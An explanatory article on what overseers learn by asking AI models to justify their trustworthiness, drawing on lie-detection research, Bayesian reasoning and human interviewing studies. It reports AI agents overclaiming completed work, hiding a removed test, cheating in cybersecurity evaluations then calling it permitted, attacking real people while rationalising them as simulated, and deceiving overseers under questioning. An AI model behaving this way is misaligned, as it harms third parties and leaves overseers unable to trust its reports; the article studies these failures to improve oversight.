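# What happens when overseers ask an AI to justify why it should be trusted

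## What overseers ask, and when an answer is informative

People who train, test and deploy AI systems often ask the systems whether they finished the work, whether they kept to their rules, and why anyone should rely on them. A justification request is any question that asks an AI to account for its conduct or say why it deserves trust. The overseer is the person, organisation or monitoring model responsible for checking the system. A judge, who may be the overseer or somebody else, reads the answer and decides whether to believe or reward it. These answers matter more as AI agents take on longer tasks, because fewer people watch each step.

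Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a typical exchange in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. A developer asked a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own) to repair a program whose database tables were missing. The agent added calls to create the tables and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before anything tried to read them. The developer restarted the server, met the same errors and challenged the claim. The agent reread its own routine only after this challenge, and found that the routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment, so the added calls had fixed nothing.

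That agent conceded the point when pressed. Yang and colleagues built their collection from conversations in which a user objected and the agent then backed down, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a challenge brings out the truth. Overseers need to ask because, in a separate random sample of 435 work reports, 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

### Three kinds of request

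An open request for reassurance, such as "why should we trust you?", isn't about a specific act or fact. A model can answer it by describing its values or training, and the session record will rarely contradict the answer. A question about a particular act, such as "did you break a rule?", has a right answer, which the record often contains. When overseers ask for checkable evidence, such as which version of the code contains the fix, they can verify the answer without having to believe the model.

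An overseer who asks a model "Did you break a rule?" is asking both what the model did and what the rule allows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their actions after they had tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, often by searching the internet for solutions or attacking machines outside the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models did not consistently acknowledge the attempt, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the act but said it was permitted, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. To learn what a model did, an overseer would do better to ask about a specific act, such as whether it searched the internet.

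Evidence can be genuine and still not support the agent's claim. In another case that Yang and colleagues collected, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done." The developer noticed that the pull request (the proposal to merge the changes) still showed conflicts, and found that the agent had pushed to the wrong repository. The passing tests were evidence about the code, but they couldn't show where the agent had pushed it. The pull request itself settled the matter, since after the repair anyone could see that it pointed to the right version.

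The database case fits more than one of these kinds. The developer challenged a particular claim, and the challenge worked because it made the agent look at the code again. If the agent had only repeated its assurance, the developer would have learned nothing.

### Lies, mistakes and missing self-knowledge

The database agent probably made a mistake rather than lied, since nothing in the exchange suggests it knew that its routine discarded the commands. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that a model makes while believing it to be false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses the similar term "knowing falsehood", which doesn't require the statement to be false. A model that believes its tests failed but reports that they passed tells a knowing falsehood even if the tests did pass.

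Some want a stricter definition. In Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?*, the computer scientist James Hendler argues that lying requires an intention to make somebody believe the untruth, and that an AI system, having no intentions, cannot lie. The definition by belief sidesteps this dispute, at the price of having to say what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three grounds:

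- The conversation contains clear evidence of the fact, such as a tool's output that states it.
- The model gives the true answer once researchers remove whatever pressure pushed it towards the false one.
- The model did well on training data that it could not have handled without taking the fact to be true.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a case that meets the test of clear evidence in the conversation. An agent had to convert a set of software tests. In its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before or while it acts, it noted that it had removed one failing test. Then, in its summary to the user, it wrote "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick. The summary is hard to excuse as merely generous, because the agent had already noted the removal.

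Usually the evidence is weaker. To study lies in controlled conditions, researchers build model organisms, which are models they deliberately give a known bad trait so they can test detection methods. Cooney and colleagues trained one to believe that its user is female and to hide this. When asked directly, it reasons that it knows the user's gender but should deny it, then tells the user it has no such information, which is a lie by any standard based on what the speaker believes. But they point out that a model fine-tuned to call the sky green might sincerely believe it, or might have learned the sentence as a reflex. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) likens such reflexes to the deception of a stick insect, which looks like a twig without having any beliefs about its appearance.

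An overseer may not be able to tell from the words of an answer whether it is a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so only its denial is a lie. Once the researchers had removed the reasoning, the transcripts were structurally identical, and an overseer who read only the answers would have had no basis for telling which model was lying.

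A model can also be wrong about itself because it lacks self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour across nine evaluations, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with measured behaviour at +0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing them the exact test items raised the correlation to +0.24. Asking about "capable AI agents in general", with the same items shown, gave +0.28. The models had a passable understanding of how AI assistants behave, but hardly any special knowledge of themselves. Their estimates of harmful behaviour were also 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for themselves than for a generic agent.

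This finding applies most strongly to open requests for reassurance, which invite this sort of self-description. A model asked to account for a particular action is better placed to answer, because the text it is working from usually includes a record of what it did.

What the overseer should do next depends on whether a falsehood is accidental or a lie. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* observes that developers can probably reduce accidental falsehoods over time. But a model that lies about its work may also lie when asked about the lie, in which case more questions of the same kind will not help much.

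### How far an answer should move the overseer

Bayes' rule gives an exact account of what an answer is worth. Write belief as odds, the probability that the model is trustworthy divided by the probability that it is not, so that 90% becomes 9 to 1. Then:

posterior odds of trustworthiness = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a trustworthy model would give a particular answer, divided by the probability that an untrustworthy model would give it. If the ratio is 1, the answer should not change how much overseers trust the model. How sincere or detailed the answer sounds matters only if trustworthy and untrustworthy models tend to differ in how sincere or detailed they sound.

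In this example with invented numbers, an overseer starts out 90% confident that a model is trustworthy. When asked to justify that trust, trustworthy models reassure the overseer 95% of the time and untrustworthy ones 90% of the time. Otherwise, both kinds admit to some fault. The overseer can also run a test that 90% of trustworthy models and 20% of untrustworthy ones pass.

| What the overseer observes | Probability if trustworthy | Probability if untrustworthy | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
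|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 90.5% |
| Admission | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 81.8% |
| Test passed | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 97.6% |
| Test failed | 10% | 80% | 0.125 | 52.9% |

Reassurance raises the odds that the model is trustworthy from 9:1 to 9.5:1, which adds about half a percentage point to the overseer's confidence. Passing the test raises the odds to 40.5:1. Admitting a fault lowers confidence by about eight points, some seventeen times as much as reassurance raises it. An admission would lower confidence further, to about 47%, if trustworthy models admitted faults 1% of the time instead of 5%.

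The lopsidedness arises because, before asking, the overseer cannot expect the answer to shift belief in either direction on average. Frequent small rises must therefore balance rare large falls. In the example, 94.5% of all answers are reassurances, so each one can raise the overseer's belief only slightly.

The calculation also depends on what the overseer wants to know. When a model admits breaking a rule, the admission is evidence of bad conduct, but it may also be evidence of honesty, since a dishonest model would more often have denied the act. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in April 2026 and then confessed. The company would have discovered the loss without the confession. According to Communications of the ACM, an earlier agent from the company Replit erased a live database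 and denied it. The two answers provide some evidence about each agent's candour but almost none about the deletions.

Real data allow a rough version of the same calculation. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models long file-review tasks and compared each report with the agent's own record, which requires no guess about belief or intent. They counted a file as opened if even one distinctive line of it had reached the agent. By that measure, the agent had opened every file in 366 of 1,140 runs, but it also claimed a complete review in 409 of the other 774. If we generously assume that every agent that had opened everything also said so, the claim is about 1.9 times as probable after a complete review as after an incomplete one. Hearing it should then raise a user's belief that the review was complete from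 32% to 47%, so a user who took the claim at face value on these tasks would have been wrong more often than right. The tasks were built to be demanding, so the 32% starting figure will not carry over to easier work.

### Measures for lie detectors

Researchers describe lie detectors in closely related terms. A detector scores each statement and flags those above some threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of lies it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest statements it flags. Dividing the true positive rate by the false positive rate gives the likelihood ratio of a flag, here in favour of a lie.

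Hollinsworth and colleagues used a probe on the two model organisms with the same denial. A probe is a classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials, a likelihood ratio of about 31. A flagged denial would be a lie about 78% of the time if one denial in ten were a lie, but only 24% of the time if one in a hundred were, because most of the flags would then come from honest denials.

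Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest statements it passes, here (94% + 97%) / 2, or 0.955. Plain accuracy can mislead because a detector that flags nothing is 95% accurate when 95% of statements are honest, although its balanced accuracy is 0.5. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. A detector that performs at chance scores 0.5 on both measures, and a perfect one scores 1.

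The meaning of "false positive rate" depends on the setting. When a study evaluates a judge who approves or rejects work, the rate is the share of wrong or dishonest outputs that the judge accepts.

### Cheap talk

Economists call statements cheap talk when they are free to make, not binding and hard to check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model. A sender who knows something that a receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. Under the paper's assumptions, the messages are more informative the closer the two sides' preferences are.

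Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extreme cases of communication between a sender and a receiver. If both want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If their interests are strictly opposed, every equilibrium leaves them no better or worse off than "babbling", in which messages are unrelated to the facts and the receiver ignores them.

Now suppose the sender is a model and the receiver is an overseer who will deploy it if confident enough. Suppose also that trustworthy and untrustworthy models both want to be deployed. If some answer raised the overseer's confidence, an untrustworthy model that knew this could give it just as easily as a trustworthy one. Once both types are equally likely to give the answer, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the answer gives the overseer no information about which type the model is, however well the model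 words it.

Actual models may not fit the assumptions. An untrustworthy model might be bad at guessing what persuades, or might have learned in training to answer such questions truthfully even when the truth weakens its case. In economic theory, *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, to verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. Training that penalises lies would move a model away from cheap talk, as does asking it for claims that the overseer can check.

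Overseers can also make promises they don't intend to keep, such as telling a model that it won't be penalized for admitting misconduct. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) notes that people routinely lie to AI systems when testing them. A model that took this into account would have some reason to doubt such a promise.

### How judged answers train a model

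A model's reassurances can become uninformative even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, because developers train it on people's reactions to its answers. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), pushes a model towards outputs that people rate highly.

People first compare or rate the model's answers to many requests. Developers then train a reward model, a separate model that predicts those ratings, because no team of raters could rate the millions of answers that training produces. A common version gives every answer a score *r* and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A scores one point higher. Finally, the model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring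 kinds of answer more likely. Some systems use ratings from another AI model but otherwise work the same way.

The truth of an answer affects these steps only through the raters, to the extent that they can tell whether it is true. For example, an agent that has checked eight files out of ten might report that the review is complete or that two files remain. A rater who sees the agent's record will prefer the accurate report. A rater who sees only the two reports may well prefer the one that sounds finished, and the reward model will learn that preference too.

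### Two hypotheses about asking

One view is that direct questions expose dishonesty that a vague or inflated summary can hide. When asked, the model must either admit the problem or state a definite falsehood, which the overseer can compare with the record or run through a detector. Training may also make honest answers to such questions a habit. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tunes models on short exchanges in which an assistant answers a factual question and then has to say whether it told the truth. In one example, the assistant names the wrong kind of cell death and, when asked, says that it was not telling the truth. The hope is that the habit will extend to hidden objectives, where the overseer does not know the answer in advance. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* is more doubtful about interrogation as a general method, because a detector of false answers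 still depends on knowing what the model believes.

On the other view, the same questions train the model to give more reassuring answers. If people's reactions to its answers feed back into training, the model learns which answers satisfy judges, whether or not they are true. Smyth and colleagues suggest that raters may score a report that discloses a gap below one that claims to be complete, in which case training would penalize the disclosure. They did not test whether this causes the overclaiming they measured.

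Both views can be right because they concern different stages. Using the invented figures again, suppose that before any training on the judge's approval, untrustworthy models reassure the overseer only 60% of the time and admit they are untrustworthy the other 40%. The question is then worth asking, because a reassurance raises the overseer's confidence from 90% to 93.4% and an admission lowers it to 52.9%. If training then rewards answers that satisfied the judge until untrustworthy models reassure 90% of the time, a reassurance raises confidence only to 90.5%. Rewarding accurate admissions instead could lower the 60% figure and make the question more informative. Either kind of training can change the question's value without changing its wording, so an overseer who measured that value before training would be relying on an out-of-date number.

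## What current models say when asked about their own conduct

AISI's cheating analysis can be used to check self-reports directly, because the institute already had a record of what each model had done. A language model monitor read each run and marked actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. Every model tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The monitor may have missed cases, so the true rates could be higher.

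When the institute then asked them whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview each called cheating acceptable in one answer and unacceptable in another.

Some of these answers may reflect genuine misunderstanding, because AISI counts any action outside the task's scope as cheating, even if the rules don't explicitly forbid it. These exercises ask a model to hack within limits, and a model that searches the internet for a solution may have assumed it was allowed to use whatever it could reach.

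Misunderstanding the rules is a poor explanation for some of the other runs. AISI found cases in which a model considered in its chain of thought whether a planned action would count as cheating, then took it anyway. If that model later called the action permitted, an overseer would have good reason to doubt it. Often, though, the chain of thought contained no mention of the cheating, so it couldn't show how the model had interpreted the rules.

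### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

A more serious case arose in July 2026, during another AISI cybersecurity test. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had access to the open internet, took harmful action against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise it was given. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the most serious attempts as unsuccessful, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

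During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the test's designers had invented them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run in simulation to find out how much this mistake mattered.

When a task outgrows the amount of text a model can work from, the model writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before a harmful step and added up to 16 clarifications, which indicated that the target was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. With each edited summary, they sometimes had the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator supplied realistic results for its actions, and sometimes only asked it about the target and the limits of the test.

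With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that continuing would be out of scope and harmful. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Other models showed the same mismatch. Six of the seven that the researchers compared often continued in circumstances where, when asked, they said a real person would come to harm. The exception was Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which never continued. However, it more often considered in its reasoning that its alignment might be under test, so its record may not mean that it is better behaved.

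These results show that asking a model about its values is a poor way to predict its conduct. Opus 5.5 said that the action would harm a real person, but so did the six models that often took it. That answer shows that a model can recognise the harm, which nearly all of these models could do. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, meaning it does little to distinguish models that would hold back from those that would not.

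Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the training details needed to test this. If they are right, interviews will tend to make a model look better aligned than it is, because its training works best on the kind of questions interviews ask.

Asking for reasons was more useful, because the researchers could check them. When asked whether the target was real, the models often argued that it was simulated, and the researchers identified 15 kinds of argument that were plainly invalid. For example, the target's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the target was an AI, but many human programmers keep such files. Another argument was circular: the exercise must be solvable, the plan depended on this person, and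 so the person must belong to the exercise.

Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 produced more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training may have favoured models whose conclusions let them finish the task, though their evidence for that cause is indirect.

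The size of the mismatch also depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, not whether a real person would be harmed, they found a clear gap between answer and behaviour in three models instead of six.

### Timing, audience and pressure

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which misconfigured cybersecurity exercises had connected its models to the real internet. In the one that worried the company most, Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and published harmful software. Anthropic's researchers cut off the record at many points, inserted a question as if a human had interrupted, and sampled the model's reply.

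The model's answers depended heavily on when it was asked. Shortly after committing to the plan, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. That figure had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the software, around action 1,400. An overseer who asked early would probably have been warned, but one who waited until the harmful step would have been told that everything was simulated.

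The evidence hadn't weakened. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the record, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the original model's reasoning clearly treated about 1% that way. The comparison isn't quite even, since the copies had to answer the question and the original model could ignore it, but the original model described 72% of the results as part of the simulation.

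The share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when Anthropic described its question as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people, though it describes the effect as not large.

Pressing the model often made its answers less candid. When it conceded some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the concession and said its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, the model first estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that estimate "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%.

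Anthropic argues that, because such answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of what the model believes. The follow-up question contained no new evidence about the target, and a model that reconsiders impartially should sometimes revise its estimate upwards, so reconsideration seems unlikely to explain the contradiction.

A plain instruction worked much better than a request to explain. At points near the model's harmful actions, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The two experiments used different points in the record, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but an overseer who wants a model to stop should tell it to stop before asking it to justify itself.

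Open questions and pointed ones also drew different answers. Anthropic reports that "What's going on?" frequently produced a different account from a question about whether the model was connected to the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar effect in a larger set of simulated exercises. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it said alignment testing in 45% of its answers. The question may have led the model to state a suspicion it had never written down, or it may have created the suspicion.

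### How much weight developers give the answers

Anthropic has already had to revise a conclusion based on its models' statements. In July 2026, it announced that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Its evidence was that the models kept calling the internet a simulation in their reasoning. By September, Anthropic thought the models' reasoning had been biased, and said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

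Anthropic still asks its models about their conduct. Its September assessment combined four methods: reading the model's chain of thought, asking it follow-up questions, rerunning edited records to see what changed its behaviour, and examining its activations. Anthropic says it trusts the first two most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, but that both depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting this honestly.

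That ranking is debatable. In the Mythos 5 case, the follow-up answers were most informative when the researchers varied the question and observed the effect, as with the private note, and much less informative when they took an answer at face value. The strongest evidence that the model's stated belief wasn't driving its actions came from the edited records. Just before the model committed to its plan, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of its reasoning that said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of harmful action hardly changed.

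An internal research model involved in another of the incidents was willing to acknowledge its biased reasoning when Anthropic questioned it, but Mythos 5 was not. An overseer cannot assume that a kind of question that worked on one model will work on another, even from the same developer.

### Asking a model to grade an answer as if another had written it

Researchers have had better results when they change whose statement they ask about. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied language models that Chinese developers had trained to censor politically sensitive topics. These models often state falsehoods about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge. They are more realistic than most model organisms because nobody built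 them to test lie detection.

The researchers put 90 questions to two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and scored the answers against more than 1,500 facts. They then asked each model to assess its own answers in two ways. In "confession", they followed an answer by asking the model whether it had just said anything inaccurate or biased. In "classification", they showed the model the same answer as if a different model had written it.

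Classification came close to the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model that the researchers used as an upper bound, but confession did worse. When asked to confess, the larger Qwen model could distinguish its true answers from its false ones, but it also confessed to more answers that were truthful. The smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones, so an overseer who believed its confessions would have done worse than chance.

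One possible reason the reframing helps is that censorship training acts mainly on what a model says in its own turn as the assistant, as Casademunt and colleagues suggest. Judging somebody else's text would then largely escape that training. In another experiment, which fits this explanation, they dropped the usual chat format and had the models continue a document that contrasted a censored "Chinese AI" with an "Unbiased AI". The models supplied far more true facts when writing as the unbiased character.

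The confession question may also prompt an apology. Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, remark that current models act abashed when called out and then repeat the behavior. A model that has learned to give in to criticism will sometimes confess to errors it did not make, as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has done. The questioner can avoid accusing the model by presenting the answer as another model's.

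A third possibility is that the reframing frees the model from its earlier commitments. The separate copies of Mythos 5 that recognised signs of a real system had the same training as the model that explained those signs away, but they lacked its long record of deciding on a plan and acting on it. This suggests that overseers asking about conduct could give the record to a fresh copy of the model and ask what the agent in it did, instead of asking the agent itself.

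In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported encouraging results from five settings in which models make statements they believe to be false. According to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary published by the education site DAIR.AI Academy, models achieved an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88 when classifying their own statements. Even models that had learned to lie could detect their own lies when asked separately.

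Later work tempers these findings. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports test cases in which detectors trained to spot lies barely outperformed models that were only suitably prompted. Larger models generally did better. The post also notes that a lie detector can only score assertions, and a model can hide a lot without asserting anything false.

Grading conduct also differs from grading facts. A censored model needs only its knowledge of history to grade an answer about Tiananmen Square, but it needs the record of the run to grade the claim "I ran all the tests". If that record is incomplete, changing the wording won't supply what is missing.

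Asking repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either. When Casademunt and colleagues pooled ten answers to each question from the smaller Qwen model, the answers still included only 26% of the facts. That rose to 73% after they trained the model on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics, so the model already contained much of the information missing from its earlier answers.

### Four causes of a false self-report

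A model may give a false account of itself because it is lying, lacks the information, has misread the rules or is playing a role. The answer can be worded identically in all four cases, but overseers can tell them apart by changing other conditions and seeing how the answer changes.

If a model is lying, its answers should change with its incentives. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested this by putting models under pressure to say something false, and found that most leading models of the time had a substantial tendency to do so. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. OpenAI's o1 is the best-known early case of persistent denial. In tests that the evaluation group Apollo Research published in December 2024, o1 schemed against its overseers and then kept up the deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions. The private-note experiment on Mythos 5 also checked whether answers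 changed with incentives, and found that the model became more forthcoming when its supposed audience changed but the facts did not.

It is hard to establish that a model doesn't know something, because it can contain information that its answer doesn't use. Africa and Pfau asked a Qwen model to infer from a blog post whether the writer was male or female, and to commit to an answer. It was wrong 29% of the time. They then selected 34 wrong answers that had persuasive arguments. A probe of the model's activations from before it began to reason recovered the right answer in 74% of those cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. Whether the model "knew" the right answer depends on how we define knowledge, and it would be a stretch to call the wrong answers lies.

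Africa and Pfau then trained models on this false reasoning to see whether they would become generally dishonest. Training on false conclusions usually had almost the same effects as training on true ones. Even training on the examples that most clearly contradicted the model's internal information led to only weak increases in other kinds of dishonesty. At least for mid-sized models after fairly brief training, one false self-report is therefore weak evidence that a model will deceive its overseers about other matters.

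Uncertainty about what models believe also affects tests of lie detectors. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of publicly available models trained to misbehave, and in most families found only limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A detector that performs well on such models may have learned to recognise a trained habit, and it might miss a real lie.

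A model that has misread the rules should change its behaviour once someone corrects it. Claude Opus 4.7 came close to this in one of the incidents Anthropic assessed. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers reran parts of the record with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The original assumption was still reckless, since the model almost never tested it. But an overseer could reduce this kind of mistake by stating the limits clearly, which would do little if the model were lying.

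Models often role-play because developers and customers ask them to. A company may tell a model to speak as a human adviser, and the model may then deny being an AI to stay in character. Cybersecurity exercises also have fictional stories, and a model may answer questions as if the story were true. This makes the AISI replay harder to interpret. A model that suspected it was in a simulation could have said that the attack would harm a real person, meaning someone who was real within the story, and then attacked because it thought nobody outside the story was at risk.

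Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because it might have been role-playing. In their larger set of simulated exercises, it had stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs and the other models in fewer than 10%, so role-playing is less likely to explain their behaviour. Role-playing also cannot excuse the original incident, in which the target was a real person.

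No single cause fully explains Mythos 5's claim that its targets were simulated. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, but some of its answers could not all have been honest. In AISI's replay, sixteen clarifications did not stop the model. In Anthropic's reruns, a single unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet always kept the model from carrying out its original plan, but in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

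## Questions meant to make lying harder

Psychologists who study police interviews encountered uninformative answers long before anyone questioned language models. In their usual experiment, students lie or tell the truth on video, and other people decide which statements to believe. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) reports that people average 54% correct across hundreds of such studies, when guessing would give 50%. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the existing studies in 2006 and found that accuracy hardly varies between settings. It also differs little from one observer to another.

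If an observer correctly judges 54% of truths and 54% of lies, a verdict of "truthful" has a likelihood ratio of 54/46, or about 1.17. That verdict would raise an overseer's confidence that an answer is truthful from 90% to just over 91%.

*Outsmarting the Liars* describes the outward signs of deceit as faint and unreliable, and recommends that interviewers ask questions that make those signs stronger.

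### Why lying might take more effort

The cognitive load approach is based on the idea that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. Someone telling the truth mostly has to remember what happened, while a liar has to keep the truth in mind while making up an alternative, hold back the true answer, and switch between true and false answers as the interview goes on. *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* adds that liars must watch the listener's reactions and control their own behaviour.

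The interviewer then makes the task harder for everybody. If truth tellers have attention to spare and liars don't, only the liars should struggle. According to *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, they should answer more slowly, contradict themselves more often, and blink more.

The best-known way to make lying harder is to ask for the story in reverse order. Vrij and Leal (2023), responding to less favourable work by Brimbal and colleagues, cite support for the technique from their own experiments and another team's. Interviewers can also give people a second task while they talk. *Measuring the cognitive resources consumed per second for real-time lie-production and recollection* used such a task to estimate how much mental capacity lying takes up.

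Unanticipated questions can make lying harder because liars may not have prepared answers to them. Two people who falsely claim to have had lunch together will probably have agreed on what they ate, but perhaps not on who sat nearer the door. Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016), in *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, reviewed 20 studies of people questioned about shared events, and seven of those studies used unanticipated questions. They found that liars who had planned together were often as consistent as truth tellers, so consistent answers to expected questions are weak evidence of honesty. An Al Qaeda training manual that police found in Manchester in 2000 tells members to practise their answers to a list of likely questions.

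Liars may also say less by choice. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022), in *Verbal Lie Detection*, describe an experiment in which truth tellers and liars carried out the same mission. The liars had to lie only about its purpose, which the interviewer never asked about, so they could truthfully describe everything they did. They still gave fewer details than the truth tellers. Difficulty in making things up cannot explain this, and the reviewers suggest that liars prefer to keep their stories simple. An account with few details may therefore reflect caution rather than mental strain.

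### The accuracy figures and their critics

Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) pooled studies that imposed mental load, encouraged people to say more, or asked unexpected questions. Fourteen of the studies compared this cognitive approach directly with standard interviews.

| | Truths identified | Lies identified | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive approach | 67% | 67% | 71% |
| Standard approach | 57% | 47% | 56% |

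At face value, the cognitive approach raises the likelihood ratio of a "truthful" verdict from about 1.08 to about 2. An overseer who was 90% confident before the verdict would be about 95% confident after it, instead of 91%.

However, the table's 71% overall accuracy cannot come from the same set of judgements as its 67% figures for truths and lies, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of those two figures.

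In *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach* (2018), Levine and colleagues reanalysed the meta-analysis's data. They objected that it had mixed different measures of success and relied on unreliable data, and that unusual control groups had inflated its results. In some studies people judged the statements, while in others a statistical procedure sorted them. Statistical procedures can use cues that people miss, so pooling the two kinds of study may attribute gains to the questions that came from the analysis. In the control groups, standard interviewing caught only 47% of lies, which is worse than guessing and makes any alternative look good. When Levine and colleagues analysed the two kinds of study separately, the cognitive approach had a much smaller advantage.

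David Neequaye criticizes the theory behind the approach. *A Metascientific Empirical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection* (Neequaye, 2022) examined 24 publications and found that researchers reuse the same justifications for the approach unsystematically. Nobody has settled which justification the approach depends on, so it is hard to design an experiment that could refute it. *A Metatheoretical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection* (Neequaye, 2023) examined seven of the justifications, including the claim that suppressing the truth is taxing, and concluded that their theoretical soundness varies and remains unknown.

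In *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars*, Walczyk, Igou and colleagues (2013) urged researchers to learn from the polygraph, whose main questioning method the US National Research Council criticised for lacking a validated theory and a standard procedure. They also examined how well each technique for inducing cognitive load would work on liars who had rehearsed.

Vrij and his collaborators have kept to the approach. Their 2022 review lists a version of it among the four most widely researched interview protocols. In a 2023 reply, Vrij and Leal restate the reasoning that lying is typically more taxing than telling the truth, so added load should leave liars with fewer resources. The hypothesis is reasonable, but restating it doesn't answer Neequaye's complaint that it is hard to test.

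Recent experiments give little support to the idea that adding cognitive load helps expose liars. Brennan and Hutchison (2026), in *The Role of Attentional Control in Deception While Under Cognitive Load*, found that response times were related to how accurately observers detected lies, but that cognitive load was not related to anything they measured. *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* found that high load made true and false responses more alike, the opposite of what the approach needs. The evidence for the approach is therefore weak even in humans. Unanticipated questions depend less on cognitive load, because a liar can lack a prepared answer without being under any strain.

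### Which assumptions carry over to a language model

A language model doesn't tire or show nerves. It can reread the conversation before each answer, so telling a story backwards mostly means rearranging text. A lying model may contradict itself when the record of a long task exceeds the text it can work from, but an honest model would have the same trouble.

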